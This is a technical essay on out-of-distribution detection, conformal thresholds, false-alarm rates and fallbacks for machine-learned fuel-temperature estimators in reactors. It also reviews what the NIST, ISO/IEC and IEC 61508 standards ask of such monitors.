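Extra inputs make it more likely that the readings determine the fuel temperature, but they spread the training data more thinly. Dividing the range of each variable into ten parts gives 10³ = 1,000 cells for three variables and 10²⁴ for the 24 inputs of Wang and colleagues' simpler network. The 1,024 simulated accidents in Chen and colleagues' first pool contain about two million time steps. Even if each time step fell in a different cell, they would occupy only two of every 10¹⁸ cells.

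Distances also become less informative as the number of independent variables grows, because the nearest sample is then not much nearer than the others. For pairs of points chosen at random in a box, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 68% of the mean with three variables and 24% with 24.

According to Guérin and colleagues, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) claim that interpolation, meaning prediction inside the convex hull of the training data, almost never happens in high-dimensional spaces such as images, and that even ordinary test images lie outside the hull. On this view, only the training samples themselves are certainly in-distribution.

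A rough calculation shows why. Wang and colleagues trained one network on 42 accidents. Add another accident of the same kind and compare all 43 at the same moment. The new one has a 2 in 43 chance of giving the highest or lowest value of any one variable. If 24 variables were independent, the chance of its falling outside the training range on at least one would be:

1 − (41/43)²⁴ ≈ 68%

The hull is smaller than the box formed by the ranges, so the chance of falling outside the hull is higher still.

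Plant variables depend on one another. In steady operation, power and flow fix the coolant's temperature rise, and a pump's speed largely determines its flow and head. In the case study with 42 accidents, the simulations differed in only two quantities. Those two and the time since the accident began determine all 24 inputs, so the plant states form a three-dimensional surface inside the 24-dimensional space. Dividing each direction of the surface into ten gives 1,000 cells, compared with 10²⁴ for the full space. The second case study varied four quantities, so with time included, its surface has five dimensions and 100,000 cells.

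This seems a good answer for simulated data, and it explains how a network trained on only a few dozen accidents could be useful. It is weaker for a real plant, where fuel ages, instruments drift and several components can fail together. Each of these can add a dimension. Engineers who rely on plant data having a low dimension would need to measure that dimension on plant records as well as on simulations, where they choose how many things can vary.

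### Being far from the data does not mean being wrong

The inequality gives an upper limit on the error that rises with distance from the training data, but the actual error can stay well below that limit. The five premises therefore don't imply that a model is wrong far from its training data. Errors close to the data reduce safety because the monitor accepts the bad estimates. If the model is right far from the data, the monitor rejects a good estimate, but a plant with a safe fallback then loses only availability, as happened in LADDR's test on severe accidents, where about half of the rejected estimates were correct.

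Guérin and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from detecting inputs on which the model is wrong, which they call inputs outside the model's scope. In one of their examples, a network classified 93.7% of a set of photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when they doubled the brightness of the photographs and to 55.2% when they tripled it. It is hard to say when the photographs became OOD, but anyone with the labels can count the errors.

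By these figures, even a perfect OOD detector would accept some wrong answers and reject many correct ones. Suppose it is given 10,000 original photographs and the same 10,000 brightened by a factor of three, and it accepts all the originals and rejects all the altered ones. It would accept 630 wrong answers and reject 5,520 correct ones. In the terms used for LADDR, its peril would be 6.3% and its degradation 37%.

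Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on two types of network and 27 sets of OOD images, which included new kinds of object, degraded images and deliberate attacks. They found that very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors by these results failed to identify the one that was best at finding errors. This is a criticism of how developers test monitors more than of the monitors themselves. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes that many OOD detectors can also find errors, provided that developers judge them on the errors they find.

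The same paper describes a monitor that looks for outputs that make no sense over time, such as an object that vanishes from one image to the next. A comparable check in a reactor would need no training data and could reject an estimate that rises faster than the fuel can heat up.

A score that is better at detecting unusual inputs can be worse at detecting errors, as PaTAS shows. When Ouattara and colleagues corrupted images of digits, the network's accuracy hardly fell. The full PaTAS score, which includes the conformity score, was much better than the network's own confidence at detecting the corrupted images (an AUROC of 0.972 against 0.631). But it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.895 against 0.974), because it gave lower scores to images that the network still classified correctly.

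Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested whether an OOD score and the network's confidence work better together. Their combined check accepts a prediction only if both exceed their cut-offs. They measured the result with an F1 score from 0 to 100, which is high only if most accepted answers are correct and most correct answers are accepted. For a classifier of 100 kinds of object, confidence alone scored 67.4 when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data and 57.0 when they were very different. Adding the best of the OOD scores they tried raised these figures to 67.7 and 59.2.

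The OOD score added a little for images very different from the training data and almost nothing for similar ones. Even these gains are best cases, because Li, Sha and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the test images. When cut-offs are chosen that way, adding a second score can never lower the result. When they set the cut-offs on one unfamiliar set and tested on another, the combined check scored 26.0 and confidence alone scored 24.4. With ideal cut-offs, the combined check would have scored 31.9.

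Their scoring also counts every accepted OOD image as an error. That is fair for a classifier given an object outside its categories, because every answer it can give is wrong. But the fuel-temperature network can be accurate outside its training range, so scoring its monitor the same way would reward the monitor for rejecting good estimates.

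## Setting the threshold, and what happens after a rejection

Every check described so far produces a score, and a plant needs a threshold to turn that score into a decision to accept or reject. Chen and colleagues chose their threshold arbitrarily. Wang and colleagues' cost rule counts mistakes over a test set, but control room operators need to know how many to expect in a day.

### Why an average over cut-offs is not enough

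AUROC summarises a detector's performance over every possible cut-off, but a plant uses only one. For example, two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.9. The first scores 90% of unfamiliar inputs above every familiar one and the other 10% below every familiar one. The second gives all unfamiliar inputs the same score, which is above the scores of 90% of familiar inputs and below the rest. If the plant can tolerate rejecting only 0.1% of familiar inputs, the first detector catches 90% of the unfamiliar ones and the second catches none.

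The gap also appears on real plant data. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested detectors on records from a sodium test loop. When false values replaced some sensor readings, one neural detector had an AUROC of 0.965. Yet at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, neither of the two neural detectors flagged more than 10% of the affected samples.

### False alarms per day

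A monitor that checks one reading a second makes 86,400 decisions a day. If it wrongly rejects 1% of familiar readings, that is 864 rejections a day. To have only one false alarm in 30 days, it needs a rate of:

1 / (30 × 86,400) = 1 / 2,592,000 ≈ 4 in 10 million

Published tests are usually far from this. A false rejection rate of 10%, which is common in image research, would mean 8,640 false rejections a day with one check per second. Checking less often reduces the number. Blakely's detectors decide every 30 seconds, so a rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day and 1% produces about 29.

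Rejected readings do not translate directly into separate alarms. If the plant drifts into a slightly unusual state, the monitor may reject every reading until it drifts back, and 864 rejections could be a single episode of 14 minutes. (Degradation is a separate measure, since it includes rejections of unfamiliar inputs for which the prediction was correct.)

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns any score into a controlled false-alarm rate, without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. The procedure has four steps:

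1. Set aside n familiar samples that played no part in training the model or building the check. These are the calibration set.
2. Score each of them so that a higher score means a more unusual input. For LADDR, this could be 1 minus the relative reliability.
3. Score the new input, and count the calibration samples that score at least as high.
4. Calculate p = (1 + count) / (n + 1), and reject the input if p is no greater than the chosen false-alarm rate α.

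If four of 999 calibration samples score at least as high as the new input, p is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. A monitor with α set to 1% rejects the input, and one with α set to 0.1% accepts it.

The method works because a familiar input is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing among the most extreme 1% is at most 1%. This holds for any score. A monitor that scored inputs at random would still reject about 1% of familiar inputs, but it would also reject only about 1% of unfamiliar ones.

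*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without knowing something about the unfamiliar inputs. It adds that a large p-value is not evidence that an input is familiar. A p-value based on the inputs also does not limit the error of the model's prediction.

The guarantee also holds only on average across the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn, while a plant has just one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) warns that the results can be systematically invalid for a large fraction of users with "unlucky" calibration data.

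### How much calibration data a plant would need

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new input scores higher than all n calibration samples. For a target of one false alarm in 30 days, p must be able to reach 1/2,592,000, so the monitor needs about 2.6 million calibration points, or 30 days of readings. The cut-off is then the highest score in those 30 days.

Even if the method's assumptions hold, a calibration set of this size has about a 14% chance of giving more than twice the intended false-alarm rate. Engineers would need about 7.8 million points, or 90 days of readings, to be 95% confident of meeting the target.

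This problem is harder to see in some versions of the formula. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) leaves out both of the added 1s, so p is zero whenever an input scores higher than all the calibration samples. A p-value of zero appears to meet any target, but with 100 calibration samples, about one familiar input in 101 gets that value.

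### Consecutive readings are not exchangeable

The ranking argument requires the calibration samples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Plant readings are not exchangeable, because shuffling a day of sodium temperatures would turn a smooth curve into a jagged one that no reactor could produce.

Because readings a second apart are nearly identical, 2.6 million of them may represent only a few dozen plant conditions. If the calibration month was cool and the next is hot, the monitor may reject readings for hours at a time. Burger (2025), in *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, describes exchangeability as a formal version of a stable process under control. He proposes a chart of p-values over time with a single limit, which seems reasonable for a factory that inspects a product every few minutes.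 But at one reading a second, the limit he gives for matching a traditional control chart, 0.0027, would produce 233 false rejections a day. The guarantee also does not apply to an accident, because an accident is not a stable process.

Calibrating the threshold on simulated accidents would make the guarantee apply to a random moment in a random accident from the same simulator, so it would not give the number of false alarms on an ordinary day.

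### Calibrating on blocks

Engineers can treat a whole stretch of data as one sample. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) does this for driving videos by taking one 16-frame window at random from each independent recording. This left 13 calibration windows in its weather test, so a single p-value could not fall below 1/14, or about 7%.

Kaur and colleagues compensate by altering each window in 20 random ways (by reversing or shuffling its frames, for example), calculating a p-value for each and combining them with Fisher's method. That method requires independent p-values, but these all depend on the same window and the same 13 recordings, so the claimed guarantee looks doubtful. In a separate test, however, the average false-alarm rate did match targets between 5% and 50%. They also acknowledge that their theorem covers only a single window. Covering a sequence would require a new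 calibration set for each window.

A simpler version for a plant is to record the highest score of each day. With 29 ordinary days on record, there is on average a 1 in 30 chance that the next ordinary day exceeds them all. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 30, engineers need 89 days, almost the same number as before, but they no longer have to assume that readings a second apart are independent. They must still assume that whole days are exchangeable, which refuelling and seasonal changes can violate.

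Using daily maxima adds no delay, because the monitor can compare each reading with the cut-off as it arrives. Windows can delay an alarm because they mix old and new readings. At one reading a second, a 16-reading window still includes data from before an accident until 15 seconds after it begins, although a large change may trigger an alarm sooner.

### Accumulating evidence over several readings

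A sequential test combines the evidence from successive readings. Cai and Koutsoukos multiply together a factor for each p-value. One of the factors they use is:

0.5 / √p

This is 5 when p is 0.01, 1 when p is 0.25 and 0.5 when p is 1. For familiar, independent readings its average is exactly 1, so the product rarely becomes large. Ten readings in a row with p = 0.01 raise it to about ten million. But when the readings depend on one another, the product can keep growing even on familiar data, so Cai and Koutsoukos restrict one version to a short sliding window. They assume that readings arrive so much faster than the system changes that those within a window differ only by noise, an assumption that is weakest in a fast transient.

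They tested their method on a simulated car that had to brake for an obstacle, sometimes in heavier rain than its vision system had been trained on. The best settings gave no false alarms in 108 normal runs and missed none of the 92 runs with heavy rain. The average detection delay was 0.7 to 1.0 seconds, in a manoeuvre that takes about 7 seconds. But 108 runs of that length add up to only 13 minutes of normal driving, so the true rate could still be more than 300 false alarms a day.

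A persistence rule is simpler still, and raises an alarm only after several rejections in a row. If each familiar reading had an independent 1% chance of rejection, three rejections in a row would occur about once every 12 days. False alarms would be much more frequent if rejections clustered. If the overall rate were still 1% but each rejection had a 90% chance of being followed by another, there would be about 86 runs of rejections a day, and about 70 of them would last for at least three readings. Reducing false alarms to one every 30 days would then mean requiring 76 rejections in a row. In one of Wang and colleagues' test accidents, a pump slows down in one second, so the alarm would come more than a minute after the pump had finished slowing.

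### Combining several checks

Different checks miss different things, so a plant might want to run several, such as a distance score, the spread of an ensemble and a heat balance. Adding the scores can hide a problem. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, an unfamiliar input raises one of two scores by 1 and lowers the other by 1, so the sum does not change.

The method calculates a conformal p-value for each score, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and compares them with increasing limits. With three scores and the paper's conservative safety factor, it rejects an input if the smallest p-value is at most α/11, the second smallest is at most 2α/11, or the largest is at most 3α/11. The limits are strict because they allow for any dependence between the scores. If the calibration set is large enough, the method also keeps the false-alarm rate for that set below α, with a stated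 probability.

In tests on small photographs of ten kinds of object, the combined method detected 95% to 98% of images from four unfamiliar sets, on two kinds of network. One of the scores used alone detected 42% to 97%. Consistency matters because operators cannot know in advance what kind of unfamiliar state a plant will enter. However, these results are at a 10% false-alarm rate. For the 30-day target, the limit of α/11 raises the minimum calibration set to about 28 million points, almost a year of readings. *A Closer Look at Generalized BH Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma et al., 2025) reports that a small calibration set also tends to degrade a related procedure, and proposes combining several sets of p-values to compensate.

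### The worst case over a period of operation

False alarms happen often enough to be counted, but a single missed OOD state may matter more than all of them. In *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vasiliuk (2025) argues that a detector's risk depends on how often outliers occur and how many samples the model processes. Vasiliuk proposes judging detectors by the expected maximum risk over a limited number of samples instead of by average risk.

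An invented case shows the difference. Suppose one reading in a million is OOD and the monitor misses a tenth of them. Averaged over all readings, the rate of missed OOD inputs is one in ten million, which seems negligible. At one reading a second, though, the chance of at least one miss is 23% in 30 days and 96% in a year. (This treats readings as independent. In a real plant, OOD readings come in runs, so there would be fewer separate events, each lasting longer.)

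Vasiliuk also found, in an analysis of image benchmarks, that errors on familiar data often make up most of the total risk. In such cases, once detection is good enough, effort is better spent on improving the model. That advice fits Chen and colleagues' network, which made many errors even on familiar accidents.

### Detection at a fixed alarm rate on a real plant

Blakely compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on the sodium loop. He added the same kinds of artificial cyber-attack to normal records from both, and set the false-alarm rate at 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day. The table shows the share of disturbed samples that the best detector in each family flagged at the second of four severity levels. The classical family consists of established statistical methods and an isolation forest.

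| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Small setpoint changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Changes that respect the physics | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Growing sensor noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
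| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The neural detectors did far worse on the plant than on the simulator for most disturbances. The best classical result dropped for only one disturbance, but each entry is the best of up to four detectors, picked after the results were known. Plant operators would have to choose a detector beforehand. No family of detectors caught the replay attack, which is expected because replayed readings are genuine ones from normal operation and can hardly look unfamiliar.

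The false-alarm rates may be too low, because Blakely set the cut-offs on data used to train the detectors. The plant was also in steady state for 96% of the recorded segments, and the records include no startups, shutdowns or accidents. The rates therefore cannot predict how often a monitor would reject readings during a transient.

### Fallbacks in a fast transient

Ferreira and colleagues observe that most studies of monitors do not examine what the system does after an alert. For a plant, the hardest case is a fast transient, when the monitor is most likely to reject and the estimate is most needed. Suppose pump 1 stops within a second while the reactor is at full power, and the fuel temperature starts to rise by 5 °C a second.

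Holding the last accepted value is the simplest fallback, but it is dangerous here because after ten seconds the displayed temperature is 50 °C too low, five times the tolerance used in the loss-of-flow problem. A safe holding time is the tolerance divided by the fastest credible rate of change, here 10 °C ÷ 5 °C/s = 2 seconds, which is enough to cover a brief sensor glitch. If the monitor uses a persistence rule, the held value may already be wrong, because the monitor keeps accepting estimates until the rule is met.

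Conventional instruments cannot replace the estimate of fuel temperature, but they can make it unnecessary for protecting the reactor. A flow meter responds quickly, and the protection system can scram the reactor on low flow. The plenum thermometer responds more slowly. If operators have used the learned estimate to run closer to the limits, the conventional settings must still be safe from that starting point.

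Ferreira and colleagues describe switching to a simpler controller as the most straightforward and widely used response. When the network produces an estimate instead of a control action, the equivalent is switching to a simpler model, such as the steady-state heat balance based on power and flow. While the flow is falling at constant power, this formula gives the temperature that the coolant is heading towards, so it overestimates the current temperature. If pump 2 then restores the flow, the fuel and coolant take time to cool, so the formula may underestimate the temperature. A smaller network trained on the same accidents would be a poor fallback because it would lack data in the same places as the first.

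Handing over to the operator takes time, so this fallback suits slow changes, such as sensor drift or an unfamiliar but steady power level. Ferreira and colleagues warn that giving control back to a human driver can be hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and the same applies to an operator who has seconds to work out why an estimate has disappeared.

Shutdown is the safest response for many reactor accidents, though the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling even after a scram. In this transient, a scram would probably be right whether or not the estimate was accurate, so a needless rejection would do little harm. The harm would come in normal operation, where one false alarm every 30 days would cause about 12 unnecessary shutdowns a year. To limit these to one in ten years, a monitor checking every second would need a false-alarm rate of about three in a billion, and a new plant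 would not have enough calibration data to demonstrate that. Letting the monitor trigger a scram therefore seems impractical unless a second, independent signal is also required.

### Alarm load

A false-alarm rate that is tolerable for one monitor may be too high for a control room with many. If 50 virtual sensors each raise one false alarm in 30 days, the operators get between one and two a day. In a real accident, monitors that share inputs may all reject at once while the conventional alarms are sounding. Grouping these rejections into one message that identifies the unfamiliar input would help. Separate cut-offs, for example rejecting below 0.5 and accepting again only above 0.7, would also help by preventing a score that hovers around 0.5 from switching the alarm on and off.

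Operators also need to know how likely a rejected estimate is to be wrong. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (2025) proposes an event tree that uses an OOD detector and a model of the detector's uncertainty to estimate the network's accuracy during operation. In an invented example, 0.1% of readings are OOD, and the detector flags 95% of them and 1% of the rest. Only about 9% of flagged readings are then OOD. If the network is right on 99% of familiar readings and 60% of OOD ones, a rejected estimate still has about a 96% chance of being right.

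Operators who see this pattern for months will reasonably learn to disregard rejections. That habit becomes dangerous in a severe accident, when the proportions reverse.

### Fallbacks that rarely run

Cutting false alarms creates the opposite problem, because the fallback then hardly ever runs. A backup flow meter can fail, or a software update can break the link to the simpler model, without anyone noticing until the monitor rejects an estimate. If hidden faults occur at random at a rate λ, and tests at intervals of T find and repair them, the average chance that the fallback is broken when needed is roughly:

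λT / 2

If the fallback develops an undetected fault once in ten years on average, the chance that it is broken when needed is about 0.4% with monthly tests, and about 10% if it runs only at a refuelling stop every two years. Engineers can avoid long gaps between tests by running the fallback continuously alongside the learned model and comparing the two, or by forcing a rejection on a schedule while the plant is steady. Steady-state tests show that the switch works, but not that the fallback is accurate in a fast transient or that operators can use it in time. For that, crews need to practise simulated accidents in which the estimate disappears.

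## What general AI and functional-safety standards ask for

An engineer who has chosen an OOD check, a threshold and a fallback still has to convince other people that these choices are good enough, and those people usually judge them against standards. A plant has to follow a standard only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. In documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), "shall" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation, and a plain description of what engineers do creates no obligation.

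### NIST on generalisation and safe failure

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists the outcomes that organisations can aim for under the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, grouped into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Two of the "measure" outcomes are directly relevant to inputs unlike the training data.

Measure 2.5 calls for evidence that the system is valid and reliable, and for developers to document any limits on "the generalizability beyond the conditions under which the technology was developed". Measure 2.6 calls for evidence that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance and that the system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits".

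Developers could meet the documentation part of Measure 2.5 before the model enters service, without a run-time check. For Chen and colleagues' network, they would record that the training accidents all end with pump 1 at 51.6% of nominal speed or more, and report how the network performed on more severe ones. Measure 2.6 concerns what happens when the pump slows further. Developers could address it with an OOD check and a tested fallback, or with a conventional scram on low flow that works regardless of what the network estimates.

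The Core does not specify how to find a system's knowledge limits. Map 2.2 only calls for developers to document them, along with how people will use and oversee the output. Developers could draw the limits around the training data, or around the region where tests found small errors. The first definition would include the band between 84% and 85% flow where the hypothetical network fails, and the second would exclude it.

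Under Measure 2.13, organisations evaluate how effective their own metrics are, which for an OOD score would mean counting the wrong predictions it catches. Under Measure 1.1, they also document any risk they cannot measure, and the error in a fuel temperature that no sensor can measure is a good candidate. NIST's online Playbook for the framework suggests reporting metrics that inform assessments of generalisability and reliability.

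NIST states that the actions are not a checklist and that organisations may choose among the categories, so a vendor's claim to follow the framework does not show that a plant's OOD check meets any particular standard.

The concept note of April 2026 sets no requirements, though the profile for critical infrastructure may become more specific. Sheh and Stanley list deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's stringent needs. One of their examples is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully in adverse conditions and alerts its human supervisors. A monitor that shows the fuel temperature estimate with a warning and a conservative upper limit might count as degrading gracefully, but one that blanks the value on the operator's screen probably would not.

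### Why IEC 61508 fits learned models poorly

IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010, is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Engineers analyse the hazards, then assign safety functions to control them and set a target for how rarely each function may fail. A function that acts only on demand must fail less than once in 10,000 demands at the strictest of the standard's four levels, and less than once in ten at the loosest.

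Because software does not wear out, IEC 61508 addresses its systematic failures through techniques for specifying, writing and testing it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually cited as TR 5469, considers how each of these techniques applies to AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the same text under the title *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

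In an ordinary protection program, an engineer can trace a requirement such as "scram if the flow falls below 80%" to particular lines of code and a particular test. For a learned model, the choice of training data replaces the specification, so there is no separate requirement to trace.

Engineers also cannot separate one part of a learned model's behaviour from the rest. In a conventional program, they can usually correct the part that handles a hazard badly and test it alone. But if they add accidents to a network's training data to correct its estimates between 84% and 85% flow, the new weights may change its estimates everywhere else.

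The third difficulty is test coverage. Testers of ordinary software often measure how much of the code their tests execute, because different situations use different branches. A network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every reading, so a single reading can execute almost all of its code. Testers could therefore reach full coverage without learning anything about the bad band.

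The table gives some of the verdicts in TR 5469.

| Technique in IEC 61508 | How it applies to AI |
|---|---|
| Tracing software requirements to system safety requirements | Works for general-purpose code, but developers may be unable to state the model's requirements fully |
| Coding standards | Work for software libraries, very difficult for the model |
| Formal proof | Possible for portions of the code, hardly for the whole application |
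| Structural test coverage | Works for the code, but is less informative than usual, and the input space is hard to cover |
| Limits on module size | Count parameters, nodes or layers instead of lines of code |
| Fault detection | Can include checking the operational domain for shifts in distribution |
| Graceful degradation | Applies when the output becomes less certain |
| Stateless design | Not appropriate |

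An OOD check thus fits into IEC 61508 as a form of fault detection, though that label is slightly misleading because a healthy plant at half power can be OOD. The verdict on stateless design also seems too broad. Chen and colleagues' network keeps no state between estimates, because its weights are fixed and it uses only the current readings.

Many other entries in the same annex list a technique as also applicable to AI. These entries provide less assurance than they appear to, because the annex covers only the elements of an AI system that existing standards can already handle. For a neural network, those are mostly the libraries and compiled code around the learned function.

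### Classes of technology and levels of use

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024 as a technical report, which informs readers but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. The committee-draft vote on part 3 of TS 22440 closed in April 2026, and a draft at that stage can still change considerably.

TR 5469 classifies an AI component by how a system uses it and by how well engineers can assure it. The examples in this table show how the levels of use apply to the fuel-temperature network.

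| Level | Use of the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system that can act on the output automatically | A high estimate triggers a scram |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, without automated decisions | The network helps diagnose a fault in the protection system and only reports it |
| B1, B2 | Only during development of the safety-related system | Engineers use the network to help choose the scram setting |
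| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Operators run closer to the limits because of the estimate, so the protection system has to act more often |
| D | Separated from the safety function, with no effect on it | The estimate appears only on an isolated training simulator |

NAMAC's advice to operators would probably be level C if a separate protection system can always scram the reactor. The level becomes A1 if the plant relies on the network for the scram.

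Technology is in Class I if existing safety standards are enough to develop and review it. Class II technology needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. Software libraries can be Class I, while a deep-learning model is more likely to be Class II or III. A Class III component has no recognised way to reach acceptable risk except at level D, where the class makes no difference.

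An OOD check could be one of the additional methods that put a network in Class II. Engineers have to judge whether it suffices, and the two examples give them little help. One is a camera network in a car and the other is a warehouse robot's depth-sensing network. Both are at level A1 and count as Class II. For both, the list of properties to address includes "domain shift", a difference between the operating conditions and the training domain. The detailed tables cover how to specify the car's data and how to verify the robot's network, but they don't analyze domain shift, the property most relevant to an OOD check.

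At levels A to C, the scheme covers only models trained offline during development. So a plant could not let its network learn from unfamiliar readings as they arrive, even though this would gradually shrink the region that counts as OOD. Engineers would have to collect the readings, retrain the network and assess the new version before installing it.

### Detection, switching and supervision

TR 5469 favors a system that tolerates a model's failures over one that relies only on a better model. It describes three arrangements: switching to a back-up, restricting the model's output, and combining several models. Engineers can use them together, or one may be enough.

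OOD inputs appear by name in the guidance on switching. The stated reason for detecting them is that developers typically cannot verify how a model will behave on them. After detection, the system switches to a safe back-up, either a conventional controller or a simple action such as turning off the power. Simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, especially when there are many inputs, as the range check on the stuck thermometer showed. Engineers may instead choose an anomaly detector based on the number of inputs, how they correlate, how they behave over time and any seasonal drift.

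Developers of a monitor have four things to consider, which are easy to apply to LADDR:

- **Faults to detect:** estimates more than 10 °C from the simulated temperature.
- **How a fault shows at run time:** a relative reliability below 0.5.
- **Benchmark performance:** the published peril and degradation.
- **Intervention:** a function that does not depend on the model.

The last is the least developed, because the published tests stop at the rejection and do not simulate what the plant does next.

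TR 5469 treats drift less consistently. It defines concept drift as a change in the relation between inputs and output, together with a change in the distribution of the inputs. In its example, a machine speeds up, so workers need to keep farther away from it, but the sensor readings stay the same, which contradicts the definition. The difference matters for a plant because an input check could in principle catch concept drift if the inputs always changed too, but it cannot catch the drift in the example or the drift caused by ageing fuel.

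Monitoring the output as well as the input can catch some errors on familiar inputs. The monitor may use a fixed limit, a limit that depends on recent inputs, or a comparison with another model. If the system responds slowly, the monitor also has to act while the back-up can still reach a safe state.

Supervision keeps the model in use but restricts what it can do. Suppose a network chooses a pump speed and a conventional heat-balance calculation gives 80%. A supervisor could allow anything from 75% to 90%. If it allowed only 79% to 81%, the network would do little more than copy the calculation, and there would be no reason to have the network.

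Fixed limits on the output are usually unsuitable when the plant responds with a delay, so control engineers use barrier functions. One common form defines a margin h that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit, and then requires:

dh/dt ≥ −k h

The margin h may shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero. If the coolant limit is 600 °C, h is 600 − T, where T is the coolant temperature. With k = 0.1 per second, the supervisor lets the temperature rise by at most 5 °C per second at 550 °C and 1 °C per second at 590 °C. The guarantee depends on an adequate model of how the plant responds. TR 5469 notes that the resulting safe regions are typically conservative.

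This works for coolant because a thermometer measures its temperature. A barrier for fuel temperature would need the network's estimate, so the network's errors would also affect the supervisor. An independent supervisor for a virtual sensor has to rely on measured quantities such as power and flow.

The remaining arrangement combines several models, for example by letting them vote. It works best when the models differ in development team, training data, sensors or type of algorithm. The ten networks in Wang and colleagues' ensemble differed only in their random starting weights, which is a weak form of diversity. TR 5469 warns that comparing models built from the same data probably will not reveal whether those data omit a hazard or some of its variations.

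A person can also act as supervisor, but that sometimes adds risk. For example, a driver who does not know about black ice might take over because the car is driving so cautiously. A reactor operator could make the same mistake by overriding the rejection of an estimate without knowing what made the input unfamiliar.

### Coverage of the data before deployment

The checks described so far start from the training data and measure how far the plant has moved from them. Under TR 5469, developers also start from the hazard analysis. They check whether the data include every safety-relevant scenario in that analysis, whether the test data cover all reasonable variations of each scenario, and whether there are enough diverse samples. They also check that results stay stable under the variations expected within one scenario.

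Comparing the training data with a hazard analysis can expose gaps before the plant is running. A hazard analysis of the loss-of-flow problem would list "pump 1 stops". Developers who looked for that scenario in Chen and colleagues' training data would not find it, and could then run more simulations instead of relying on the monitor to detect the gap during an accident.

An annex, taken mainly from another guideline, describes measures for low, middle and high levels of requirement. At the low level, developers make sure they have some data for each major risk factor and for combinations of factors that together create a risk. The middle level adds pair-wise coverage, in which every pair of values from two factors appears in the data at least once. At the high level, developers set a standard for each risk and may require every combination of values from three factors.

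Suppose engineers vary four quantities, as in Wang and colleagues' second case study, and divide each range into five bands, giving 5⁴ = 625 combinations. A well-chosen set of 25 accidents can include every pair of bands from different quantities, but only 4% of the full combinations. Covering every combination of bands from three quantities takes at least 125 accidents, or 20%. If the fuel overheats only when pump 1 stops, pump 2 fails to respond and the power is high, a set chosen to cover pairs could miss that accident.

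A distance check is a useful complement here because it can detect a missing full combination. The hazard analysis is still needed to determine whether that combination is dangerous.

The annex lets developers review and loosen the coverage standard when they cannot get enough training data for a case, provided that they record what system integration tests will check individually. This looks risky for a reactor. Real data are hardest to get for severe accidents, so the standard could end up loosest where the network is least tested. An OOD check would have to reject the network's estimates in such accidents, and the fallback would have to handle those cases.

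TR 5469 recognises simulation as a source of data for dangerous situations and lists accurate "ground truth" among the benefits of simulation. The same clause calls for developers to support a simulator's results with evidence, such as a comparison with the real world. The comparison between GOTHIC and EBR-II did not provide this evidence for fuel centreline temperature.

### Comparisons from aviation, chemistry and European law

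The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards a run-time check by asking applicants, in non-binding guidance on machine learning, to define an operational design domain for the learned component and monitor whether inputs stay within it. A design domain can include states missing from the training data, so a plant would also need an OOD check. In 2025 EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

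Chemical regulators use models that predict a substance's properties, including toxicity, from its molecular structure. The OECD's 2004 principles for validating such models call for "a defined domain of applicability". A separate principle calls for measures of how well the model fits its data, how robust it is and how well it predicts. Chemists therefore have to show both that a substance is within the domain and that the model performs well there. Showing the two separately would also suit a reactor, where an estimate's accuracy depends on more than closeness to the training data.

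The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. These include AI systems used as safety components in the supply of electricity. The Act sets no numerical levels. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards with the technical detail. Following such a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission has listed it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

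### No named method, metric or pass mark

Neither the NIST Core nor TR 5469 prescribes an OOD detection method, a metric for judging it or a required score. The NIST items describe outcomes without specifying how to achieve them. TR 5469 mentions anomaly detection, dropout, ensembles and Bayesian networks, but only as options from the literature. Using LADDR with a cut-off of 0.5 would not by itself meet or violate either document.

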